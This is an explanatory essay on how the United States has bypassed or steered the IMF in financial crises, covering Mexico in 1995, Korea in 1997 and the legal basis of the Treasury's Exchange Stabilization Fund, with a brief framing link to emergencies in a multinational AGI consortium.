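# Great-power bypass of multilateral institutions in financial crises, and what it implies for emergencies in an AGI consortium

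## What does it mean to go around the IMF?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which grew out of the Bretton Woods conference of 1944 and now has 191 members, lends to member states that run short of foreign currency. In several crises since the 1990s, its largest shareholder, the United States, has acted outside the IMF or ahead of it, using its own money and setting its own timetable. These episodes are also relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Under some proposals, several states would jointly fund, govern and use an AGI project through a consortium. One member of the consortium could likewise be much stronger than the rest, and an emergency could leave little time for a vote.

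### How a country runs out of dollars

A country needs foreign currency, mostly dollars, to pay for imports and repay foreign debts. It earns dollars by exporting and receives more from foreign investors and lenders. The central bank keeps reserves of foreign currency for times when more goes out than comes in. If it has promised to hold the exchange rate steady, it has to sell dollars from those reserves to people who want to exchange their local currency.

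Trouble starts when foreign money stops coming in and begins to leave. Weisbrot (2016), an economist and critic of the IMF, reports that Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea, the Philippines and Malaysia together had a net private inflow of $93 billion in 1996 and a net outflow of $12.1 billion in 1997, the year of the Asian crisis. That swing was worth about 11 percent of their combined output. As money leaves, the local currency falls, and firms that borrowed in dollars but earn in local currency see their debts grow relative to their income. Some go bankrupt, which scares off more investors.

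The process can quickly feed on itself. Suppose a government holds $10 billion in reserves and has $30 billion of short-term debt falling due over the next six months. In an ordinary year it can manage, because lenders "roll over" the debt, lending again as the old loans are repaid. But every lender can see that the reserves cover only a third of the debt, and if enough of the others might refuse to renew, it makes sense to refuse first. This is called a run, and it can push a government into default even though it could have repaid everyone given a few more years. A run can also spread to other countries. *Tequila Hangover*, a chapter of the IMF's official history, reports that in January 1995 Jack Boorman, who headed the IMF's policy department, warned his boss about "self-fulfilling investor pessimism" spreading from Mexico to other countries. Mexico's central bank had just lost $6.4 billion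 of reserves in one week, and at that pace a loan that arrives a month later may come too late to help.

A lender of last resort is an institution that lends in a panic when nobody else will. If creditors believe the money is there, most of them no longer need to rush to pull theirs out, and the lender may pay out much less than it promised. A country's central bank does this for its commercial banks, and can create as much of its own currency as it likes. It can't create another country's currency, though, so a country short of dollars has to find a lender abroad. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, can create dollars without limit, while the IMF has to lend from a pool of about $1 trillion, according to Reuters' *IMF's Georgieva says finalizing quota review would ensure 'scary' lending firepower* (2026).

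There are two long-standing objections to such lending. The first is that if the country really cannot pay its debts, the loan only lets the quickest creditors get all their money back and leaves the country owing the rescuer instead. During a run, it is very hard to tell whether that is the case. The second is moral hazard, the tendency of people to take more risk when they expect others to bear the loss. Investors who escape one crisis without losses may lend more carelessly before the next.

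Writers disagree about whether the IMF is a lender of last resort. Stone's *Controlling Institutions*, a political scientist's study of power inside international organisations, gives the IMF primary responsibility for that role. Weisbrot replies that in 1997 it could have supplied the reserves to stop the Asian panic and chose not to. The two claims are compatible because Stone is describing the IMF's assigned job and Weisbrot is describing its conduct. In practice the IMF does lend in panics, but only after bargaining over terms, which takes time.

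### How the IMF normally lends

Each IMF member has a quota, a capital share roughly in line with the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member must provide to the IMF, how many votes it gets, and how much it may borrow. The normal borrowing limits, which the IMF confirmed in December 2024, are 200 percent of quota in a year and 600 percent in total. Borrowing above either limit is called "exceptional access" and requires extra steps.

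The IMF's standard loan is the stand-by arrangement, which it pays out in instalments as the borrower meets conditions. *Strengthened Decision-Making Procedures Under Exceptional Access Policies* (Kincaid 2024), a background paper for the IMF's evaluation office, describes the usual path to a loan. A government asks for help. Staff in the department for that region write a policy note, other departments comment on it, and management (the Managing Director and deputies) approves a negotiating position. A staff team, called a mission, then meets the government to work out how much money it needs and which policies it will change. Those changes, such as a cap on the budget deficit or a minimum level of reserves, are the loan's conditionality. The government usually puts its promises in a "letter of intent" (factsheet, *IMF Lending*). Once staff and the government agree, management sends a report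 to the Executive Board, whose directors represent all members and approve loans.

The directors then get time to read the report and ask their governments for instructions. The Board normally required three weeks for this in 1995, according to the IMF history, and two weeks by 2020, according to the IMF's *Streamlining Procedures for Board Consideration of the Fund's Emergency Financing* (2020). In September 1995 directors agreed to a faster track. Under it, staff aim to send the papers out within about five days of a deal, and the Board can decide as early as 48 to 72 hours after they go out, according to the IMF's *Emergency Financing Mechanism* (1995).

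The Board's reading time is only a small part of the delay. IMF staff calculated in 2020 that the first payment of the IMF's rapid emergency loans came, on average, three to four months after a shock. The fastest, to Mozambique in 2019, took more than three weeks. These figures count from the shock, so they include the time a government spends deciding whether to ask for a loan. Governments often put off asking because a request is embarrassing and the conditions are unpopular at home. Mexico waited more than two weeks into its crisis before announcing that it would seek an IMF loan.

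### Who has the votes

According to the IMF's page on voting power, member countries elect the 25 directors of the Executive Board, singly or in groups, and the Managing Director chairs it. The Board of Governors, usually made up of finance ministers or central bank heads, ranks above the Executive Board. It holds all the formal powers but may delegate most of them.

IMF members with larger quotas, or financial contributions, get more votes. Every member gets the same small number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs) of quota. The SDR is the IMF's unit of account, and its value is based on a basket of major currencies. In October 2026 the IMF still listed the US quota at SDR 82,994.2 million. That gives the United States about 830,000 votes, plus fewer than 1,500 basic votes, or about 16.5 percent of the total. Ethiopia has 4,459 votes, or 0.09 percent,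 according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*.

A 50 percent increase in all quotas has been pending since December 2023, and the Board moved the deadline for members' consent to 15 November 2026. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* points out that the increase would leave the distribution of votes and the American veto unchanged.

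That veto covers treaty amendments and quota changes, but not ordinary loans. Amending the IMF's founding treaty requires three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the voting power, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement*. Quota changes also need 85 percent. The other members together hold only about 83.5 percent, so they cannot pass either without the United States. An ordinary loan needs only a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with 16.5 percent, can neither approve nor block one alone. In February 1995 the loan to Mexico passed even though seven European directors with about 32 percent of the voting power, nearly twice the American share, appeared to oppose it.

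Still, voting shares only partly explain who decides, because the Board rarely votes. According to Weisbrot, Karin Lissakers, then the US director, told Congress in 1998 that the Board had held only 12 formal votes in its last 2,000 funding decisions. Kincaid notes that the Board very rarely turns down a loan request, since a refusal would damage both the IMF's credibility and the country's recovery plan. So the real decision has usually been made by the time a proposal reaches the directors. Weisbrot concludes that the US Treasury makes it, at least for developing countries. The lack of votes doesn't prove that by itself, because management may hold back proposals that a majority would reject, in which case voting shares still matter a great deal.

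### Three ways around the Board

"Bypass" means acting in a crisis outside a multilateral institution, or committing the institution before its formal decision. It does not include the United States voting for a loan and gathering allies behind it, which is how the system was designed to work. A dominant state also has a third, related route, informal control, which is influence over an institution's decisions that does not run through its voting rules.

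A great power can go around the IMF by lending its own money. In 2008 the Federal Reserve sent dollars to other central banks through swap lines, agreements in which two central banks exchange currencies and reverse the exchange at a set date. The lender picks the borrower, sets the terms and bears any loss, and the other IMF members have no say. Lending this way requires a strong outside option, meaning what a state can achieve without the institution. Stone thinks that only the United States regularly has an attractive one. But he argues that constitutional barriers generally keep even the US government from responding to foreign crises with the speed or resources of the IMF. The Federal Reserve, which did respond in 2008, is legally independent of the president.

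A dominant state can also help commit the institution before its board decides. On 31 January 1995, President Bill Clinton announced a rescue package for Mexico that counted on a record IMF loan, a day before the Executive Board approved the loan. The Board could still legally refuse, but a refusal after such an announcement could set off the collapse the loan was meant to prevent. The state needs the Managing Director's cooperation to do this, because only management can bring a loan to the Board.

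Management can also commit the IMF without a great power's backing. The 2002 and 2003 rules for exceptional access require management to consult the Board before it concludes talks on a loan or says anything in public about the amount. Kincaid examined 43 exceptional-access cases and found evidence of this consultation in fewer than a third, typically on the same day as the public announcement. Exceptional-access loans made up about 85 percent of commitments from the IMF's main lending account between 2002 and 2022, excluding one credit line with separate rules.

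The least visible way to go around the IMF is to steer it from within, before its Board has a proposal to vote on. After Argentina's crisis of 2000–01, the IMF's evaluation office wanted the Board to make critical decisions, rather than leaving them to direct dealings between management and the major shareholders. Stone sees those dealings as part of the IMF's design, in which a weak Board and a strong management preserve a back channel for the United States. Leaders of poorer countries know about this channel and ask Washington to intervene on their behalf, usually in return for some political concession.

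The reforms that followed Argentina gave directors an early briefing on each exceptional loan, but the briefings were not very good. Kincaid found that the policy notes sent to management averaged 37 pages, while the notes for directors typically ran to 11. In nearly half the cases, directors had a day or less to read their notes before the meeting. About a third of the notes on loans from the main account omitted the size of the loan, even though management already had a figure. A director with so little time or information can hardly get useful instructions from home. A large shareholder that talks to management directly needs the note much less.

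Real cases mix these routes. In March 1994, after the murder of Mexico's leading presidential candidate, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve opened a $6 billion swap line for the country. Mexico could draw on it only if the IMF's Managing Director sent a letter supporting its economic policies, and he promptly sent one. The United States supplied the money, while the IMF's endorsement came from its Managing Director rather than from a decision of its Board. Bypass is a matter of degree, ranging from an IMF loan that American officials merely lobbied for, which is barely a bypass, to a Federal Reserve swap line with no IMF involvement, which is close to a complete one. The degree depends on whose money is at risk, who sets the conditions, and whether the other members could still reject the plan when it became public.

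## Why would a state that already dominates an institution go around it?

The United States can shape many IMF loans by talking to management before the Board meets. Going around the IMF puts American money at risk and annoys the other members, so a government with that much influence seems to have little reason to do it. The political scientist Randall Stone offers an explanation in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). He begins by asking why the other members put up with American influence at all.

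### The bargain between strong and weak members

Stone's model has two sides, a leading state and the other members. *Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013), a later summary, distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power means votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside normal channels, for instance by lobbying the Managing Director, and using it has a downside for the state. Structural power comes from having an attractive option outside the institution that would hurt the other members if the state used it. In finance, the United States has structural power because it issues the currency that other countries run short of.

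In ordinary times, the leading state lets the formal rules operate because it broadly agrees with what the institution does and watching every decision would be a waste of effort. In a crisis where it has a lot at stake, it can accept whatever the normal procedure produces, intervene informally despite the drawbacks, or act on its own. The other members know that a state with a good alternative can't credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it. Their own promises are more believable because they have less to gain by breaking them. So the two sides make a trade in which the leading state gets temporary control when its stakes are high, and the weaker states get more formal say the rest of the time than their size would otherwise earn them.

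This trade doesn't have to be written down. Stone argues that powerful countries will find ways to tilt decisions unless something stops them, and that members can only choose how difficult the tilting is. A weak board and private negotiations make it easy, while a court that has to give legal reasons makes it hard. If nothing made meddling difficult, it would become routine and the weaker members would leave, but if it were too difficult, the leading state might leave instead. Stone defines legitimacy as voluntary participation, so in his model an institution loses legitimacy when members start to leave. *The Dilemma of Informal Governance*, a later paper by Verdier, presents a model that also relies on outside options. Verdier finds that these options can sustain informal arrangements when the conflict between states is mild, even though the arrangements are not self-enforcing.

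A small example, with numbers invented for this purpose rather than taken from Stone, shows how the trade can hold together. Suppose an ordinary member gains 10 in a normal year, loses 30 in a year when the leading state overrides the rules, and would get 0 outside the institution. If overrides happen in a share *p* of years, its average yearly gain is

10(1 − *p*) − 30*p* = 10 − 40*p*

The member's average yearly payoff is zero or more as long as *p*, the chance of an override in a given year, is at most one quarter. With an override every fifth year, the member gains 2 a year on average and stays. With one every third year, it loses more than 3 a year on average and is better off leaving. A better outside option lowers the limit. If leaving were worth 5 a year, the member would tolerate overrides in only one year out of eight.

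Now suppose the leading state also gains 10 in a normal year, but a crisis comes every fifth year and following the rules then would cost it 50. If it always had to follow the rules, it would average −2 and leave. If it can override the rules in a crisis and avoid the loss, it averages 8 and stays. The others average 2 with the overrides and would get nothing if the leading state's departure made the institution useless, so they accept being overruled. The example makes leaving look easier than it is, though. A country that expects to need an IMF loan soon cannot easily leave, so its staying is weak evidence that it is content.

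Stone uses the model to predict that American influence should appear as exceptions to the rules, and only for countries that matter to the United States and urgently need the money. He also predicts that institutions should delegate less to their staff where members' long-term interests conflict, which is how he explains why the World Trade Organization has less autonomy than the IMF. Finally, as American structural power declines, the United States must intervene less often if it wants other members to keep participating. Stone worried that it was doing the opposite, and saw evidence that the legitimacy of the IMF and the WTO had already suffered.

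The model also suggests that open bypass should be rare. According to Stone, a state uses structural power best when other states give way in advance, so it never has to exercise its outside option. When the United States does lend on its own, either other states have not given way or the institution could not deliver what the United States wanted.

### How a sixth of the votes becomes control

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company by making more effort than the other owners. The IMF's Executive Board doesn't amend the loans that management proposes, because the borrower has already agreed to the terms, so a government that influences the proposal has most of the available influence over the loan. Smaller shareholders rarely try to influence proposals, since their interests seldom clash with American ones.

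Secrecy adds to the advantage. Directors do not see the mission briefs, which set out how far the IMF's negotiators may go. Officials told Stone that this was necessary because a director who knew the staff's bottom line might pass it to the borrower. But the US director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before they left and after they came back, so the rule left the other directors less well informed than the American one. When a proposal reaches the Board, most opponents abstain instead of voting no. PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, calls this a "norm of deference" in its report on a talk about the book.

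Stone tested the theory on IMF programmes in 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on foreign debt or changes to banking rules, and counted how many categories applied at each review. The average was six. If the staff were trying to expand their power, they would have imposed conditions in the most categories on the most desperate borrowers. If the United States was doing favours for its friends, important countries would have faced conditions in fewer categories, but only when they were in enough trouble to ask for a favour. The data fitted the second pattern. In ordinary countries at ordinary times, the IMF's staff seemed to set conditions largely as they chose.

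His count leaves out "prior actions", the steps a government must take before the Board approves a loan. In a severe crisis, these can be some of the most painful parts of the deal.

### What happened in six crises

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office gave Stone access to confidential files for a study of six crises: Mexico in 1995, Indonesia and Korea in 1997, Russia and Brazil in 1998, and Argentina in 2001. He also interviewed current and former officials. The full paper relied so heavily on classified material that the office could publish only a summary, *IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance*. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the study on trust. But Stone had better access than most other scholars, and the summary is more critical of the IMF than official publications usually are.

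In all six cases, the staff's regular reports to the Board gave no usable early warning of the crisis. According to Stone, this was because the staff did not trust the Board to keep information confidential, governments resisted criticism of their own economies, and staff had to defend management's view in front of the directors. A board that learns of a crisis only after it has started is poorly placed to decide how to respond.

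Once a crisis began, the normal limit on borrowing, then 300 percent of quota, no longer applied. The borrower asked for an amount it thought was politically possible. The G7 deputies, the officials just below the finance ministers of seven large rich countries, usually settled the figure on a conference call in which the United States played a central part. In some cases, even with the files, Stone could not easily reconstruct how they chose the amount. Directors were most likely to argue later about the size of the loan, and it was their most common reason for abstaining.

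The Board had more indirect influence on the conditions. Management tried to anticipate objections because it would not bring a programme to a vote without a comfortable majority, which in practice meant the support of the G7. Stone found that informal pressure from G7 officials on the content of programmes peaked in the Asian crisis. The United States was dominant in setting structural conditions (changes to how an economy is organised) in Indonesia and Korea. In Brazil, it was dominant in supporting the existing exchange-rate regime, which the Brazilian authorities were determined to defend.

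Enforcement worked differently because the default is strict. If a borrower misses a target, the next payment stops unless the Board grants a waiver. Large shareholders often urged management to propose one, so their influence nearly always made the IMF more lenient. According to Stone, weak enforcement was pervasive in Russia and Argentina and contributed to their crises. In earlier statistical work on 26 post-Communist countries, he also found that the IMF suspended programmes for much shorter periods if the country received a lot of American aid. A similar study of 53 African countries showed that British and French influence also weakened enforcement for countries close to them.

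Stone also reports that in most of the six cases, American preferences "did not differ significantly" from those of the other G7 countries or from the strategy the IMF preferred. This makes the rest of his evidence harder to interpret, because if everyone in the room wanted roughly the same programme, an American official's presence doesn't show that he changed it.

### Korea, 1997

The Korean case shows how far a state can steer a rescue from within the institution. In the autumn of 1997, Korean banks and finance companies owed about $30 billion in very short-term foreign currency debt, and foreign lenders were becoming reluctant to renew it. According to *The Crisis Spreads to Indonesia*, part of the IMF's official history, almost nobody outside the central bank knew that it had deposited a large part of its reserves with overseas branches of Korean banks, which had already committed the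 money to cover their own debts.

The Korean government first tried to avoid the IMF. The United States wasn't willing to lend on its own, partly because the Mexican rescue had been a political ordeal. A bailout for a country whose companies were beating American ones would have been even harder to sell. Most US finance officials also thought that Korea could look after itself and that a rescue would create moral hazard. Japan refused to ask its banks to stop withdrawing money and wouldn't open a swap line unless Korea had an IMF programme. On 16 November the IMF's Managing Director, Michel Camdessus, flew to Seoul in secret to discuss a loan.

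Negotiators agreed on a programme at the start of December. According to Stone, senior US Treasury officials were "intimately involved" in the details of the talks. When Japan tried to influence the programmes in Korea and Indonesia, the United States firmly pushed it back. (Washington had also helped to block a Japanese proposal for a separate Asian fund that year.)

The terms, which the IMF's evaluation office lists in full, went well beyond budgets and interest rates. Korea closed nine merchant banks. It agreed to raise the ceilings on foreign ownership of shares, to let foreign institutions take over Korean ones in friendly deals, and to set a timetable for ending trade subsidies and restrictive import licences. The Korean negotiators fought hardest over the bank closures and higher interest rates, which they feared would bankrupt heavily indebted companies. They gave in on interest rates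 only after Camdessus intervened in the final stage. The overnight rate then rose from about 12.7 percent to 25 percent, the legal maximum until parliament raised it a few days later.

The $57 billion package had failed to stop the outflow by mid-December, according to Euromoney's *Background to the negotiations*. Euromoney's *Korea stares into the abyss* describes a meeting at which international bankers heard that Korea had less than $6 billion of usable reserves and was losing more than $1 billion a day. At that rate, the reserves would have lasted less than a week.

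Bankers heard that a "second line of defence", loans from governments on top of those from the IMF, was supposed to back the package. But paying out these loans posed a problem for the US Treasury and other governments. If the banks kept withdrawing their own loans, taxpayers' money would go into Korea and straight out again to the banks. So the banks came under pressure to keep lending. They heard that this was in their own interest, and that a Korean default could threaten the world's financial system because Japanese banks had lent Korea so much. As in any run, no bank had much reason to stay unless the others did, so someone had to coordinate them.

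On 24 December, the IMF and Korea announced a revised programme with faster IMF payments, and creditors agreed to a coordinated rollover of the debt. Korea promised to carry out many of the earlier reforms sooner. The IMF could lend its own money and set the conditions, but the commercial banks answered to regulators and finance ministries in the G7. Stone argues that this is why the dominant role in such crises has to go to governments that can promise large sums and have access to the banks.

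Korea fits one part of Stone's theory badly. His 2008 article predicts that the United States will intervene to reduce a friendly country's conditions, but in Korea it was closely involved in setting unusually broad ones. Stone considers a rival hypothesis, that American businesses lobby for conditions that open foreign markets, and rejects it based on his data from 96 countries. Yet the Korean terms on foreign ownership and imports look more like the result of such lobbying than a favour to an ally. His count of conditions would also have missed some of these terms at first, because the government accepted the changes to foreign ownership and takeovers as prior actions.

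### Did the IMF need steering?

A simpler explanation for the Korean programme is that the IMF's staff and management wanted it anyway. According to the IMF's official history, the IMF had urged Korea throughout the early 1990s to open its financial sector and reduce the government's role in the economy, and Korea had mostly declined. In 1997, Korea needed the money and could no longer refuse. The history also attributes much of Indonesia's structural programme to World Bank staff in Jakarta, and notes that Indonesian officials wanted to break up the monopolies. The IMF has some interest in showing that it made up its own mind, but its advice to Korea was on record before the crisis began.

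Indonesia in February 1998 is a more informative case, because Washington and senior IMF staff disagreed. President Suharto had signed a programme and almost immediately undercut it. Stanley Fischer, the IMF's second-in-command, and Hubert Neiss, who ran its Asian department, privately urged the United States to lead a stronger show of political and financial support. The US government would not offer money or support further IMF lending. Australian ministers then went to Washington to argue for Suharto, but persuaded neither the Treasury nor Camdessus. Senior finance officials from the United States, Japan and Germany oversaw the talks when they resumed in March. American reluctance seems to have mattered more than the preferences of senior IMF staff, although Suharto's behaviour had given lenders plenty of reason to wait.

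American power could also explain why the staff and Washington agree. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, point out that Stone's formal model gives the staff no strategic role and lets the leading state veto a decision after the fact. That describes changes to IMF quotas well, but not ordinary loans, which the United States cannot veto. In their own model, based mainly on the World Bank, the staff care only about getting their projects approved. Preparing each project is a burden on them, and they are worse off still if it fails.

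The American vote matters even without a veto. If the leading state holds 16.5 percent of the votes and approval takes half, a project needs about 40 percent of the other members' votes when that state supports it and about 60 percent when it opposes it. So the staff will put forward a weaker project if the leading state likes it, and hold back a better one if it doesn't, without the Treasury having to ask. From the outside, this would look the same as if the staff happened to agree with Washington.

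In Malis and colleagues' model, as an institution's staff become better at judging projects, the other members follow their advice more readily and the leading state's votes count for less. Past a certain point, the staff no longer need the leading state's support, and that state may prefer to leave. A state might therefore go around an institution because the institution had become too competent to be useful to it. This result is not backed by data, and the model assumes for simplicity that the leading state cares only about politics.

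Copelovitch (2014) gives the other large shareholders more weight. He studied IMF lending to 47 countries between 1984 and 2003 and concluded that the staff's freedom depends on how much the five largest members care about a case and how far they disagree. The staff have more freedom when the five are split than when they all want the same thing. If he is right, American control depends partly on agreement within the G7 and is less secure than Stone's "temporary control" suggests.

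International financial institutions do not always do as the United States asks. Malis and colleagues cite a State Department report from April 1978 on more than 500 loans voted on at these institutions since the start of 1977. The United States opposed 10 of them and abstained on 17, and all 27 were approved. Between 1992 and 1996, it cast more than 100 votes against development bank loans on environmental grounds, and nearly all of those loans passed too. Stone can account for these defeats, since they were mostly routine decisions in which the United States had little at stake. The evidence for American influence is strongest where the United States won exceptions, such as the lenient treatment of Russia, and weakest where it backed what the IMF had been recommending for years.

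### When influence inside the IMF is not enough

When the United States steers the IMF instead of going around it, other countries share the cost. Stone notes that the IMF can also lend without congressional approval, and that in an emergency it can raise more money than the US foreign aid agency, and raise it faster. Marc Leland, an assistant Treasury secretary under Ronald Reagan, called the IMF "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

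But even a state that dominates the IMF cannot make it move much faster than its procedures allow. Even on the emergency track, staff have to agree on a programme with the borrower first, which may take too long if the country has a week of reserves left. Korea got through partly because creditors agreed to stop withdrawing money, and they might not have agreed.

Influence over the Board also doesn't enlarge the IMF's pool of money. Members need time to add to it and, in many cases, a vote in parliament. Even a record IMF loan covered only part of the 1995 package for Mexico. When banks worldwide are short of dollars at once, as they were in 2008, only the Federal Reserve can supply enough.

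Steering also depends on whether other members are willing to defer. They defer readily when they care little about the outcome, but less readily when a loan looks like a favour to an American neighbour at their expense, which is roughly how several European directors saw the Mexican loan. If large shareholders object, management may have to shrink or delay the loan, and either can make a rescue fail during a run. A state that expects this has a reason to commit its own money first.

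Acting alone has limits too. Creditors live in many countries, so an American loan to Korea in 1997 could have ended up with Japanese banks, over which the US Treasury had no authority. A government lending on its own also has to judge the borrower's policies, set conditions and take the blame for them. Stone argues that international organisations give such efforts a credibility and legitimacy that even the strongest state lacks by itself. But they can't make a borrower keep its word. Suharto signed his January 1998 programme after a call from President Clinton and visits from senior officials of most of the G7, and then told his cabinet that it need not carry out the programme in full.

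The most basic limit is legal. When Thailand ran out of reserves in the summer of 1997, the United States could not contribute to a rescue because Congress had restricted the use of the Treasury's money for that purpose. Those restrictions expired in September, two months after the crisis broke.

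## Which powers let the United States lend abroad without asking Congress or the IMF?

The United States can lend abroad in a crisis from two sources without a new vote of Congress. One is the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), a pool of money at the US Treasury. Restrictions on the ESF kept American money out of Thailand's rescue in 1997. The other source is the Federal Reserve, which can swap newly created dollars for foreign currency. Different laws govern them and different people control them, but the United States can use either without the consent of the IMF's Executive Board.

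### A fund left over from the 1930s

Congress set up the ESF in January 1934 to keep the dollar stable, at a time when European governments were using similar funds to influence exchange rates. The United States had just devalued the dollar against gold, which made its gold stock worth more in dollars, and $2 billion of the profit went into the new fund. Under a 1945 law, the Treasury used $1.8 billion of that to pay part of the American subscription to the new IMF, according to the Congressional Research Service's 1999 history, *The Exchange Stabilization Fund of the U.S. Treasury Department*. The fund, which later helped the United States bypass the IMF, has grown since that payment mainly through interest and trading gains, so it doesn't depend on a yearly vote for money.

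Congress deleted the original purpose in 1976, because the dollar no longer had a fixed value to defend. Under section 5302 of Title 31 of the U.S. Code, the Treasury Secretary may now, with the President's approval, "deal in gold, foreign exchange, and other instruments of credit and securities". These dealings must be consistent with American obligations in the IMF on orderly exchange arrangements, but the Secretary judges whether they are, and no other government official may review the decision.

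Congress added a time limit in 1977. If a loan to a foreign government will last more than six months out of twelve, the President must tell Congress in writing that "unique or emergency circumstances" make this necessary. Congress does not vote on the statement. Presidents have sent three such statements, for Mexico in 1982 and 1995 and for Brazil in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund* (2026).

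The Treasury must also send two congressional committees a detailed account of the fund within 30 days of the end of each month. Audited accounts follow each year. The Treasury Department's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Financial Statements* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, came out in January. Congress receives all of these reports after the money has gone out. In an August letter, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) complained that the Treasury had used the fund to buy Japanese yen two weeks earlier and still had not disclosed how much it had spent.

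For most of its history, the ESF made small, short-term loans. Its largest agreement between 1980 and 1994 was for $1 billion, with Mexico in August 1982, and Mexico repaid what it drew within ten days. Peru borrowed $470 million on 18 March 1993 and repaid it the same day. According to the Congressional Research Service, most of these deals were part of a larger package, usually ahead of an IMF programme or in support of one. Used this way, the fund covers a gap until the IMF's money arrives and hardly bypasses the IMF.

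### How much of the fund is cash?

The ESF has far fewer dollars readily available than its total assets suggest. The Treasury Department's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Balance Sheet* (2025) lists total assets of $219.9 billion on 30 September 2025. About $175.6 billion of this was in SDRs, a reserve asset that the IMF creates and allocates to its members, but the fund also owed $158.2 billion for the SDRs allocated to the United States. Another $19.5 billion was in euros and yen. Only $21.9 billion was in US Treasury securities, the part the Treasury can quickly turn into dollars. The $20 billion line it offered Argentina the next month could have used up more than nine-tenths of that.

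The Treasury can raise more dollars from the SDRs in two ways. The first is to sell them to other IMF members that want them. The Treasury's *Exchange Stabilization Fund Balance Sheet* (2026) records two sales in July 2026, of SDR 300 million to Angola for $408 million and SDR 40 million to Papua New Guinea for $54 million. Both are small compared with a financial rescue.

The quicker way is for the Treasury to issue SDR certificates to the Federal Reserve, which pays for them in dollars. The law permits this only to finance purchases of SDRs or exchange stabilisation operations. The Treasury issued $5 billion of certificates in December 2024, bringing the total outstanding to $15.2 billion. On paper, that leaves about $160 billion of SDRs with no certificates issued against them.

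The ESF can raise dollars from its euros and yen through a similar arrangement called warehousing, in which it sells foreign currency to the Federal Reserve and promises to buy it back later. The Federal Reserve normally limits this to $5 billion. It raised the limit to $20 billion in 1995, but the Treasury has not used warehousing since 1992. The extra dollars from both certificates and warehousing come from the Federal Reserve, so a very large ESF rescue would probably need its help.

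### Was the 1995 loan to Mexico legal?

At the end of January 1995, after his request for $40 billion of loan guarantees for Mexico met strong opposition in Congress, President Clinton turned to the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF) for up to $20 billion. Some of the money was for 90-day swaps, which nobody had much reason to question. The rest could be used for swaps lasting up to five years and guarantees of Mexican government debt lasting up to ten.

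The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, approved all of it. Its written opinion, *Use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund to Provide Loans and Credits* (1995), is dated 2 March, nine days after the Treasury signed the agreements, but the office had given its advice orally before the signing. Walter Dellinger, who signed the opinion, reasoned that swaps and guarantees are both ways of dealing in foreign exchange and credit. Steadying the peso also fits the IMF's founding treaty, in which members promise to promote a stable system of exchange rates, and the Secretary's decision on that is final. Clinton had dealt with the six-month limit by declaring unique and emergency circumstances in a joint statement with the leaders of Congress, who agreed that he had "full authority" to act.

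Dellinger admitted that no earlier ESF loan was comparable in size or length. The only one since 1977 to run past six months was a $600 million loan to Mexico in 1982, with a term of up to a year.

The history of the six-month rule was also awkward for Dellinger. When senators drafted it in 1976, they considered limiting the ESF to short loans to keep it from competing with the IMF. A Treasury official objected that a natural disaster, a trade embargo or an assassination might justify a longer loan. The committee accepted this, but wrote in its report that the ESF should never "compete with the IMF" and that the government should make "every effort" to arrange longer loans through the IMF or similar bodies. Dellinger replied that the American loans complemented the IMF's own and that assassinations had helped to cause Mexico's troubles. His reading is probably right, since the warning appears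 only in the committee's report and the text of the law plainly allows longer loans, but it helped his case that the IMF was lending too.

In 1989, the Treasury thought it "highly unlikely" that it could justify a loan to Poland from the Exchange Stabilization Fund (ESF), because without an IMF commitment Poland had no way to guarantee repayment. Such a loan would have been closer to foreign aid, so the Treasury asked Congress for authority instead. It still lent Poland $86 million from the ESF at the end of December, which Poland repaid in six weeks. Mexico, by contrast, had both an IMF loan and a source of repayment, its oil export revenue, which passed through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

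A year later, Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) found "no basis to disagree" with the legal opinions, mainly because the law gives the Secretary such broad discretion (*Mexico's Financial Crisis*, 1996). GAO did not examine whether Mexico could repay, but it noted that the oil account offered less protection than it appeared to. More than $6 billion had flowed through the account between March and November 1995, or about $23 million a day on average, but the amount in it on any one day would not have covered a major default.

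The critics cared more about who should decide than about the wording of the law. In a Senate speech, *The First Anniversary of the Mexican Peso Crisis*, Alfonse D'Amato (1995), a Republican senator from New York, said that the Clinton administration had "circumvented Congress" and used the ESF as the President's "personal piggybank". He called this use of the fund "unprecedented, and legally tenuous". He was mostly right that it was unprecedented, but his legal argument was weaker because he said the money was meant to support the dollar, a purpose that Congress had removed 19 years earlier.

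His objection about Congress is harder to dismiss. The administration had asked Congress for one kind of help, met resistance, and then used money that didn't need a vote. Congressional leaders had endorsed the change of plan in a joint statement, but their endorsement could not replace the other members' votes.

### The limits that lapsed

Congress responded in April 1995 with the Mexican Debt Disclosure Act. It required monthly reports on the loans and barred further lending to Mexico through the ESF or the Federal Reserve until the President certified, among other things, that the loans had adequate backing and no projected cost to the United States. The rescue continued, and Mexico borrowed another $7.5 billion from the ESF in the three months after the Act became law.

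Congress set broader limits in the spending laws for fiscal years 1996 and 1997. For any ESF loan of more than 60 days to a foreign country, the President had to certify that it had no projected cost and an assured source of repayment. A loan of more than $1 billion for more than 180 days needed an act of Congress. The President could waive that requirement by certifying that a foreign crisis threatened American interests or the international financial system. Congress then had 30 days to pass a resolution of disapproval, but the President could veto it, so opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to stop a loan the President was determined to make. The laws exempted the existing package for Mexico.

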